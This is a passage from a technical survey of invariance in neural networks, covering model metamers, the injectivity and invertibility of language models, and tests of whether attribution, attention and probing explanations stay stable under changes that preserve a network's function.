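Some invariances are harmful because they cover changes that alter the correct answer. Jacobsen and colleagues called this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) and demonstrated it with invertible classifiers. They combined the class scores of one image with the rest of the final representation of another, then ran the classifier backwards. The result looked like the second image but had the class scores of the first. These images are the reverse of adversarial examples, since people see a change but the network's answer stays the same.

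Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding any features that predict the label. If fur is enough to identify every cat in the training set, the loss does little to reward detecting ears too. In a second paper that year, some of the same researchers argued that adversarial training can make the problem worse. It trains a network to give the same answer after any sufficiently small change, even though altering a few pixels can sometimes turn one digit into another. This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' results, because adversarial training can add unwanted invariance close to an image and remove it further away.

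Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method of Tausani and colleagues, searches for the most extreme changes that a single unit tolerates. Let a(x) be the unit's activation, h(x) the representation at an earlier layer (or the pixels themselves), and x* a reference image. The method has two objectives:

- stretch: make ‖h(x) − h(x*)‖ as large as possible;
- squeeze: make |a(x) − a(x*)| as small as possible.

The two objectives usually conflict, so there is no single best image. The method ranks one candidate above another if the first is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. An evolutionary algorithm then varies the best candidates by changing the 4,096 numbers that an image generator turns into each image. The method needs no gradients, so neuroscientists could in principle use it on living neurons.

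Tausani and colleagues first applied the method to 77 class units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using images that strongly activated each unit as references. When they stretched the pixels, the new images were further from the references than photographs typically are from each other. The activation was only loosely preserved, falling by 34% on average, but most of the images activated their unit more strongly than 99.9% of photographs do.

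The invariances found depended on which layer was stretched. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed viewpoint or the number of objects. A unit that responds to cups can therefore tolerate several different kinds of change, and searching only one layer would miss most of them.

They then showed 25 people such images, this time made from photographs, for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among 12 categories. Overall, people recognised the images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from a standard one. This advantage shrank with depth, as the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise when the search stretched deeper layers, while the standard network's images were easiest to recognise when it stretched the deepest one. Ordinary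 feature visualisations had not revealed this, since people recognised those of the adversarially trained network about as well as photographs.

The decline may depend on the kind of adversarial training. The network in the human experiment was trained against changes limited in total size. A ResNet-50 trained against changes limited at each pixel showed no such decline, although its images were tested only on other networks, not on people. The image generator also affected the results by suppressing the fine, noise-like patterns that standard networks usually produce, so an unrestricted search might have found much less recognisable images.

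### Invariances shared between networks

If quirks of individual networks make metamers unrecognisable, a metamer shared by several networks should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by alternating between networks every ten steps of the search, so the result has to lie near the intersection of their equivalence classes. Metamers made with four convolutional networks were recognisable even at late layers, whereas late-layer metamers from a single network were not.

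With four vision transformers, the combined metamers looked unnatural and were not recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images, but these still scored low on recognition. Other networks scored the images, so a low score shows poor transfer between networks, not that people couldn't recognise them. The success with convolutional networks is also weaker evidence of shared invariances than it seems, because four sets of activations restrict an image more than one set does. Some improvement would be likely even if the networks had no important invariances in common.

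*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) compared invariances on a larger scale. A visual encoding model predicts a person's brain responses to an image, here from the activations of a pretrained classifier. The researchers fitted 1,280 such models to brain scans of eight people, covering two visual areas and 80 classifiers from 15 architecture families. They then made 9,000 metamers, each designed to preserve the predictions of all the models in one family.

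The error measure is 0 if a metamer leaves a model's prediction unchanged and 1 if the prediction changes as much as it does between two unrelated images. The error averaged 0.087 within the family that produced the metamer and 0.413 in other families. These models had all learned to predict the same kind of brain data, but an image change that hardly affected one family's predictions often affected another's considerably, so prediction accuracy does not determine what a model ignores.

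Transfer also depended on direction. A metamer made for family F might work for family G even though one made for G did not work for F. Most of this asymmetry arose because some families produced metamers that transferred widely, while metamers from many sources worked for other families. The pattern was stable across images and largely the same when the metamers were evaluated with models of a different person's brain.

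*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to graphs, such as a set of research papers linked by citations. A graph network updates its representation of each node using those of the node's neighbours. Xu and colleagues started from random node features or random links and adjusted them until the network's activations matched those for a real graph. Several standard architectures were extremely invariant, and changes to their design and training only partly reduced this.

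Xu and colleagues describe the remaining problem as a gap between these networks and human-like invariance, but people don't naturally perceive citation graphs, so there is no human invariance to compare with. Their score instead penalises a network for giving the same labels to two graphs with very different features or links. This isn't always a mistake, because a network can ignore many of a paper's words and still be right if the citations are enough to determine the paper's topic.

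### Language models that lose nothing

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the usual kind of language model is almost surely injective, or one-to-one, meaning that different texts always give different outputs. The output here is the model's final hidden state at the text's last token, the vector from which it predicts the next token. An injective model keeps all the information in the text, whereas everything so far assumes that networks discard information.

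The theorem has these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.
- The vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite.
- Every component is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU does not because of its corner at zero.
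- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a normal distribution.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that any two different texts share a final hidden state is zero. The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' final hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Random initial weights therefore give the two texts different hidden states with probability one. They also show that a gradient step cannot map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none, so training preserves the result.

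A small calculation shows why collisions are so rare. If a unit computes w1x1 + w2x2, the inputs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) give the same result only when w1 = w2, which is a line in the plane of possible weights. The example network is on this line because both its weights are 1, but randomly chosen weights would almost never be equal. If x1 and x2 can take any value, other inputs will still collide whatever the weights are, since many pairs give the same weighted sum. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because it covers only texts of limited length, and there are finitely many of those.

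There are also finitely many possible stored images, since each pixel has a limited set of values. But many image classifiers use ReLU, which can return exactly zero over a whole region of inputs and weights, so exact collisions need not be rare. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to vision transformers.

They also looked for collisions in six trained models, counting two texts as a collision if their hidden states were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two texts were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs, again without finding a collision. The theorem doesn't cover models whose weights are stored at very low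 precision, but tests on these found no collisions either. The tests cover a tiny share of all possible texts, so the general claim depends on the proof.

The same paper introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact text from hidden states. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token and repeats the search at each later position. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials. It uses the gradient to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

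Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2. This search adjusts a continuous vector and converts it to a token only at the end. At its best setting, it recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token texts exactly. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. The failures came from the search rather than from collisions, since the mismatch with the true hidden states after a wrong token was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for correctly recovered texts.

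### Keeping information and using it

SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. By the theorem, the last state alone identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) shows how difficult such recovery can be. Badger froze small language models and trained a decoder to recover texts of up to 512 tokens from the last token's final state. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right for a transformer trained to predict the next token, hardly more than the 4.7% for an untrained transformer, and 33.5% for one trained to reproduce its input.

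Both results can be true. Badger accepts that different texts in a finite data set almost always have different states, but considers a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with reasonable effort. A tiny difference between two vectors is enough to make a function one-to-one, but that difference may be useless to a decoder, and later layers may not use it either.

Suppose we add 0.001·x3 inside both ReLU units of the example network, and let each input feature take only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The hidden layer then retains x3. At (0.2, 0.3, 0.7), the first hidden unit is 0.5007, and we can read x3 = 0.7 from its last digit. But if the network answers "yes" whenever its output is at least ½, x3 never affects the answer, because x1 + x2 is always a multiple of 0.1 and x3 can add at most 0.001.

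For language models, exact equality of hidden states is therefore the wrong definition of invariance, since almost no two texts would ever qualify. One alternative is to allow a tolerance ε and treat two texts as alike if

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε.

The right ε depends on the layer, as the distances of 0.001 and 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B suggest. Feather and colleagues' comparison with random pairs is one way to set a scale. With any tolerance, text A can be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are more than ε apart. Inputs therefore no longer fall into separate equivalence classes, and a chain of small steps can lead a long way from the start. Distance also weights all directions equally, although later layers may amplify a small difference in one direction and suppress a large one in another.

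The other option is to define invariance by behaviour, so that two prompts are alike if the model gives the same answer to both, or nearly the same next-token probabilities. This matches what people usually want to know, such as whether a model's answer changes when someone rewords a question or changes an applicant's name. Counterfactuals and sufficient conditions already define "the same" this way.

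Behavioural invariance holds only for the behaviour tested. Suppose a user gives a language model a contract and asks who signed it. Changing the delivery date probably won't change the answer. But if the user then asks when the goods will arrive, the date matters, and the model can still use it because later positions have access to the earlier hidden states. A test of invariance in a language model therefore has to specify what comes after the prompt. An image classifier with a fixed set of categories doesn't need this because it takes no follow-up questions.

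Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may also keep information that recognition does not use. A visual system could represent an object's identity and orientation along separate directions, and use only the identity directions to name the object. Its answer would then be invariant to orientation even though its representation was not. The networks in the study were mostly trained on a single task, and Feather and colleagues think training on several tasks might encourage this kind of representation.

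### A fault or only a difference

Whether a mismatch with human perception is a fault depends on what the network is for. It is a fault for Feather and colleagues, who tested networks as models of human sight and hearing, because if people cannot recognise a late-layer metamer, that layer does not describe how people recognise things. Other tests can miss the problem, as three of the first five image networks ranked among the top four on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Passing the metamer test proves little on its own, however, since a network that copied its input would pass.

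For a network that only has to sort photographs, an unrecognisable metamer is weaker evidence of a fault, because ordinary training doesn't determine how the network responds to noise. The mismatch does no harm if no such input ever reaches the network. It becomes a security problem if an attacker can choose the inputs, because they could send an image that the network accepts as a face but no person would.

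People might have individual quirks too. Nobody can test this by synthesising metamers for a particular person's brain, because that would require access to all its internal responses. If each person's visual system had its own metamers that other people couldn't recognise, the networks would not be unusual. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and design substantially reduced the networks' quirks, so a recognition system does not have to have so many. This shows that the quirks are partly avoidable, but not that people lack them.

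Human perception is also a poor standard for some tasks. A network that reads medical scans may be valuable because it detects patterns that doctors overlook, and a speech recogniser may rightly ignore an accent that listeners notice. An invariance is a fault if the ignored property changes the correct answer on inputs that the network will meet. The classifier tested by Jacobsen and colleagues has this fault, since its scores stayed the same when the content of the images changed class. FaceNet is too sensitive by the same standard, because it responds to glasses, which do not change a person's identity.

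Even a harmless mismatch can mislead someone reading an explanation. When a heat map highlights a dog's head, people may assume that the network registered ears, eyes and a muzzle, because that is what they see there. The metamer experiments show that a late layer can have nearly the same activations for such a picture and for an image in which people can't find any of these features.

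## Explanations that change when the function does not

The metamer experiments hold a network fixed and look for different inputs that it treats alike. A similar test for explanation methods makes a change that leaves the network's outputs the same, then checks whether the explanation changes. If it does, the explanation depends on something other than the function the network computes.

### Two networks with one function

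Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same scores for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed this requirement, argue that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, regardless of how the network is built. They also think the scores shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent sets of weights training happens to reach from its random starting point.

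Methods that use only the network's outputs, such as occlusion, LIME and Shapley values, satisfy the requirement. The gradient satisfies it because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps are. Integrated Gradients averages gradients, so it does too.

LRP and DeepLIFT fail. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

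g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g both return 0 when x1 is below 1, and above that their formulas agree. Both return 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the scores (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g.

The threshold of 1 causes the difference. In f it belongs to the output unit, whose incoming sum rises by 2 while its output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of both inputs, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g the threshold belongs to the unit that receives x1, so DeepLIFT reduces only x1's contribution, from 3 to 2. Each calculation is reasonable by itself, but ratios of finite changes, unlike derivatives, can give an input different contributions depending on how the same function is built.

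Scores can also agree across the two networks and still be wrong. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU, so it gives x2 a score of zero in both networks, even though raising x2 slightly at (3, 1) lowers the output.

### Shifting every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how the data are encoded. They added a constant m to every input and replaced each first-layer bias b with b − w·m, where w stands for the unit's weights. The two changes cancel:

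w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

All activations and outputs therefore stay the same, and so do the gradients with respect to the input.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" describes an experiment on a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second version of the network takes values from −1 to 0 and gives the same output for each image. The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input and LRP did not. The Integrated Gradients maps changed when the baseline was a vector of zeros, but not when it was a black image, because black is 0 in one encoding and −1 in the other. SmoothGrad's maps changed only when the method whose scores it averaged also produced different maps.

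The example network shows the same pattern. After a shift of −1, the network becomes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), and the input (0.2, 0.3, 1) becomes (−0.8, −0.7, 0).

| Method | Scores before the shift | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (0.2, 0.3, 0) | (−0.8, −0.7, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (0.2, 0.3, 0) | (−0.27, −0.23, 0) |
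| Integrated Gradients, baseline of lowest values | (0.2, 0.3, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 0) |

A shift can also be designed to mislead. Kindermans and colleagues computed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the heat maps for a digit but was small enough to leave the digit visible in the image. The cat appeared with gradient times input, LRP and both versions of Integrated Gradients, but not with PatternAttribution, which derives its reference points from the covariance of the data and so compensates for the shift.

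With Integrated Gradients, the scores change only if the baseline doesn't shift along with the data. If it does, the path from baseline to input has the same shape and the same gradients, so the scores can't change. A uniformly black baseline stays fixed when a cat-shaped shift is added to the data. Gradient times input always measures from zero, so it has no baseline to adjust. Readers of a heat map therefore need to know how the data were encoded. People would notice a cat in a picture of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar manipulation would be hard to spot in audio or text. Normalising the data can undo a particular shift, though they warn that it won't protect against every transformation.

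### Symmetric inputs

Some networks have invariances by design. A classifier of heartbeat recordings, for example, may give the same answer wherever in the cycle the recording starts. Let g·x stand for the input x after such a change, so that f(g·x) = f(x). Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, ask how an explanation e should respond. A list of influential training examples or of concepts should stay the same:

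e(g·x) = e(x).

This property is explanation invariance. A heat map should instead move with the input:

e(g·x) = g·e(x).

This is explanation equivariance. The score for either property is the similarity of the two sides, averaged over the possible changes, so a perfect method scores 1. The tests covered networks for heartbeats, molecules, 3D shapes, text and images.

Heat maps based on gradients or perturbations pass if the change only rearranges the input values and leaves the baseline unchanged. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation failed because they use random baselines. In the example network, swapping x1 and x2 never affects the output. But with the baseline (½, 0, 0), which the swap changes, Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1/6, 1/3, 0) at the input (1, 1, 1). The swap does not change this input, so an equivariant method would give x1 and x2 equal scores.

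Influence functions and other scores computed from the loss are always invariant. Methods that compare representations, or detect concepts in them, are invariant only at layers whose activations are invariant. In a convolutional layer the activations shift with the image, so a concept detector trained there may recognise stripes on the left and miss them on the right.

Crabbé and van der Schaar repair such methods by averaging over all the changes in the group G:

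e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(g·x), summed over every g in G.

Starting from a changed input only reorders the terms in the average, so the result stays the same. With heat maps, one must also move each map back before averaging. In the example, this gives (¼, ¼, 0).

Averaging an explanation over changes to the input multiplies the computation by the number of changes. There may be more than 10³² ways to reorder the points of a 3D shape, so the average can only include a sample of them. In the experiments, invariance rose steadily with the number of changes included. However, averaging only makes an explanation consistent, and it would do the same for scores unrelated to the network.

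The results were worse for networks that were only nearly invariant. During training, one image classifier's outputs stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections, but its gradients lost their equivariance. This can happen because a function's slope can change much more than its value. Adding 0.01·sin(100·x1) to a function changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. A gradient map that includes such ripples is accurate, so its poor equivariance score comes from the network rather than from an error in the method.

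### Small changes to the input

Crabbé and van der Schaar also cite studies in which attackers changed the input imperceptibly to alter heat maps almost at will, while the prediction stayed nearly constant. Researchers often treat this fragility as a defect of the attribution method.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that many such tests require only that the two inputs get the same class. The network's score for that class may have changed considerably, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Networks can be very sensitive to small changes to the input. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image, their network misclassified about half of the copies, and with a limit of 0.06 it misclassified 85%.

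Their alternative compares an input x only with inputs x̃ that satisfy two conditions:

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |F(x̃) − F(x)| ≤ δ,

where F is the score for the predicted class before conversion to a probability. They train a separate image generator for each x to produce such inputs, then average the distance between the attributions for x and x̃.

This is a fairer comparison, but even a faithful method can do badly on it. In the example network, the inputs (0.49, 0.5, 1) and (0.51, 0.5, 1) have outputs of 0.99 and 1, but their gradients, both correct, are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline barely changes between these inputs because it averages gradients over the whole path from the baseline. It is more stable because it is less local, but stability doesn't make a method more faithful, since a method that returned the same heat map for every image would be perfectly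 stable.

### Rescaled weights

Explanations of a network's internals often rely on activations or on gradients with respect to weights, and a reparameterisation can change both without changing the function. Suppose we rescale the first hidden unit of the example network again, this time multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10. The unit's activation at (1, 1, 1) rises from 2 to 20, and the gradient of the output with respect to its incoming weights falls to a tenth of its previous value.

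Before the change, these gradients were equally large for the two hidden units. Afterwards, ranking the units by these gradients would make the second seem ten times as important as the first. Ranking them by the gradient for the outgoing weight would reverse the order, because that gradient equals the unit's activation, which rises tenfold for the first unit. Setting the first unit's activation to zero gives a consistent answer, since it lowers the output by 2 in both versions of the network.

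Transformers allow similar changes. Each of the parallel heads in an attention layer multiplies its input by one matrix to get queries and by another to get keys. The products of queries and keys determine the head's attention weights. Multiplying the query matrix by c and dividing the key matrix by c leaves these products unchanged, but it divides the query matrix's gradient by c and multiplies the key matrix's gradient by c.

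Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured how much such changes affect rankings of heads. In 66 audits of single layers in text classifiers, Kim rescaled the heads by different amounts, confirmed that no predicted label changed, and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. The median overlap was 1/3, so typically only one of the three heads remained in the top three.

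Kim also proved that suitable scales can produce any ranking of the heads. If a is the squared gradient norm for one matrix and b for the other, the head's combined score after rescaling is

√(ac² + b/c²).

This has no upper limit as c grows, so one can raise the scores one after another until the heads are in the desired order. The proof assumes that neither gradient is zero.

Engineers use these rankings to prune models by removing the heads that seem least important. Kim pruned 22 heads from each of two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions before pruning. The two sets of heads differed in only four places, but one pruned model had an accuracy of 50.92%, close to chance, and the other 94.84%. The original weights led to the worse result, so a ranking isn't trustworthy just because it comes from the weights that training produced.

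This was the largest gap in 14 such audits. Public models are also only mildly unbalanced, as Kim could equalise their paired matrices with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Mild rescaling led to an accuracy gap of less than one percentage point on the sentiment task, but 17.89 points on another task. Some model-compression software routinely rescales weights, so rankings made before and after compression may differ.

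Three remedies gave identical top-three heads in all 66 audits: equalising the paired matrices before measuring, multiplying each gradient norm by the norm of its weights, and removing a head and observing the effect. Kim notes that a consistent ranking can still be a poor guide to pruning. Gradients with respect to inputs depend only on the function, so they stay the same when the weights change but the function does not. Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients therefore pass the test, but gradient-based importance scores for heads may not.

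### Weights that agree only on the data

Rescaling preserves the output for every input, but far more changes preserve it only on a given data set. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studies large regions of such changes. A flat ocean is a convex set of weights, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The set contains the trained weights, and across it the outputs for the data stay the same or vary by at most a small tolerance. Rescaling, by contrast, generally moves the weights along a curve.

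These regions have several sources. If an input feature is zero in every example, its weights can take any value. ReLU units add much more freedom, because when a unit is off for an input, changing its incoming weights doesn't affect the output for that input as long as the unit stays off.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured the regions in small networks trained on handwritten digits. In networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, they counted the independent directions in which one layer's weights could move. Once accuracy was high, between 16% and 64% of the directions in the second and third layers left the outputs unchanged to begin with. In the combined regions, at least 90% of directions were safe up to a distance of 0.316, at least 100 times as far as for ordinary directions. The share of directions that initially left the outputs unchanged depended heavily on width and depth. By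 the end of training, the share in the second layer was 6.7% with 32 units per layer and 87.9% with 256, but zero in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units.

Most of this freedom extended beyond the images used to find it. When new digits doubled the size of the set, 93.8% to 99.0% of the directions in the hidden layers still worked. Testing a network on more data of the same kind would therefore do little to narrow down its weights.

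Even explanations that pass the rescaling test can change when the network's outputs on the data do not. Suppose that x3 is 0 in all the data, and set the first hidden unit's weight on x3 to 5 in the example network. No output on the data changes, but the input gradient at (0.2, 0.3, 0) goes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 5). This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks would differ on inputs with a nonzero x3. But if x3 is a pixel that is always black, the gradient map highlights it even though it has never influenced a prediction.

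### The dispute over attention weights

The same question applies to attention weights, which a network computes anew for each input. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a hidden state hₜ at each position. Attention gives each state a weight αₜ, and the network predicts from the weighted average Σαₜhₜ. People often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a prediction.

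Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights were the reasons for a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently. The average rank correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the data. Jain and Wallace also searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

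One reason is that a recurrent network's hidden state for one word also contains information about other words. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a word can affect the output through the network's memory as well as through attention, so the attention weights capture only part of its effect. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the average correlations were higher, at 0.48 to 0.84.

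Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review also has 179 words, while the network gives only one output, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

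They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. Fixing all the weights to be equal hardly hurt performance on two news tasks, so they dropped these as test cases. They then took the weights from a trained attention network and imposed them on a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. For comparison, they used weights from an adversary, a network they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect:

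| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much more useful than the adversary's on every task except anaemia, so they are not arbitrary. But this doesn't show that the attention network's own predictions depended on them. A highlighted word may be informative in general without being the reason for a particular prediction. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that some alternative weights emphasise words irrelevant to the task without affecting the classification.

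*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that if predictions don't determine the attention weights, one can't claim that the prediction would have differed had the weights been different. The paper considers grouping nearby weights that lead to almost the same prediction into equivalence classes, so that only a move from one class to another counts as a difference. The weights for "waste" and "was" would then be equivalent only if they fell into the same class.

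### When an explanation should depend on the implementation

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply suggests a broader objection to these tests. The network computed its attention weights, so an account of how it works should include them, even if other weights would have led to the same prediction. Explanations of how networks work may therefore rightly differ between two networks that compute the same function.

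For example, in the network g, x1 must exceed 1 before its unit responds, while in f the threshold applies only after the network has combined both inputs. An engineer who plans to modify one of these networks needs to know where its threshold applies. DeepLIFT's scores differ between the two networks, but they don't show that there is a threshold, and a reader will take them as shares of credit for the output. Implementation invariance is the right standard for that claim, because if a bank tells an applicant how much her income counted towards a decision, the answer shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent networks the bank installed.

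A claim about mechanism needs a different standard, because some changes to the weights leave the mechanism the same. Rescaling a hidden unit changes the scale on which its activation is measured but keeps the steps of the calculation the same. If an explanation ranks the unit differently afterwards, the new ranking reflects an arbitrary choice of scale. Kim points out that rescaling changes a head's query and key matrices but not their product. A description based on such products can distinguish networks that work differently without depending on scale.

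It is less clear how to treat a weight change that affects the network only on inputs unlike those in the data. For example, if a pixel is always black (zero) in the data, changing its weight alters what the network would do if the pixel were lit, but doesn't alter any calculation on the data. Whether that counts as a different mechanism depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover only inputs like those in the data or every input the network could receive.

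## Concepts: probing for them, testing them and building them in

Heat maps score pixels, but people usually describe a picture with words such as "striped" or "curved beak". Concept-based methods relate a network's activations to concepts like these. A layer can contain a concept that has no effect on the output. In the example network, the first hidden unit equals x1 + x2, so it shows whether the sum is above 1.5. But the output is 1 whether the sum is 1.2 or 1.8, so crossing 1.5 never changes it.

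### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. It might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy may mean that the activations contain the property in a usable form, or only that the probe learned the task from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept its tag in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model:

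| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

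Some papers question this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" always gets the same random tag, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the control rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task and ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper questions whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. It probably doesn't, because activations that identify the word make the tags easier to learn.

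A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would rescue a direct answer when copied into it. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outscored this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

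### Erasing a concept

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the property the probe found. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing it. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted from the activations the directions that the classifier used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the network on the edited activations. If this reduced performance more than deleting the same number of random directions did, the network had probably used the property.

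The experiment used BERT, an early transformer, to predict words. A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. But erasing this information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasing the property harmed word prediction. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in layers before the erasure, which the test does not cover.

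Erasing parts of speech did far more damage, but much of it came from the method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activations and the average of the rest. LEACE removes all linear information about the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Without any erasure, BERT's accuracy was 94.1%:

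| Method | After erasing parts of speech | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated deletion, original study | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Repeated deletion, new study | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. Repeated deletion removed 585 directions in the original study and 765 in the new one, leaving hardly anything for the later layers to use, while mean projection removed 45. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but erasing them lowers its accuracy by 23 to 29 percentage points, not 80. The true figure could be higher, since all these methods remove only linear information and later layers may recover the concept in some other form.

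Correlated concepts are harder to isolate. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe still gave some weight to other features under the most favourable conditions it could construct for learning one concept alone. Erasing what such a probe found also damages those features. Some concepts have no "absent" state. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark of concept explanations for large language models, applied LEACE to symptoms, which a patient may not have, but not to gender or occupation, because changing either means replacing one value with another.

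### Naming units by labelled regions

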